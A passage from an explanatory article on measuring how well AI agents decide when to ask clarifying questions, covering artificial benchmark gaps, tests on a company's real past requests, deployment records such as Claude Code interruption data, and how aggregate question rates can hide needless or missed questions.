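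The gaps are artificial too. A researcher who deletes a detail from a complete request knows what is missing and what the right answer is. Real users may leave out details they have not yet decided, in which case there is no existing answer to recover.

A company can reduce both problems by testing agents on its own past requests, unedited and in their usual proportions. The people who wrote the requests can answer the agent's questions and mark the ones they found needless. This takes more effort than running a simulation, but a sales department may learn more from 50 such requests than from an agent's high rank on a public benchmark.

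None of these benchmarks measures how carefully people check the finished work, although people can become less careful when a system asks them questions. A trial with real users should therefore include some faulty results and count how many people notice the faults.

### Records from deployed agents

Developers can see how often their agents ask in everyday use, but they have published little of this data. One exception is Anthropic's comparison, mentioned earlier, of how often Claude Code stops to ask and how often users interrupt it. It doesn't show whether the questions were useful. It also doesn't show whether the agent asked whenever it should have, because users interrupt only when they notice a problem.

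The overall rate of questions can hide both unnecessary questions and missed ones. Suppose 20% of requests are unclear and an agent asks a question on 20% of requests. It may be asking about exactly the unclear ones. But if it asks at random, only a fifth of its questions fall on unclear requests, and it misses four fifths of the unclear requests.

If users often dismiss an agent's question or answer "you decide", it was probably not worth asking. If they often correct the same assumption after the agent has finished, the agent should probably have asked about it. To estimate the value of the questions the agent already asks, a developer could withhold them in a random sample of low-risk tasks and compare how often users correct the results with and without them. To find the questions it misses, the developer would have to ask users what they had wanted from finished tasks in which the agent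 asked nothing, because a manager who received figures for the wrong quarter, for example, may never have noticed.
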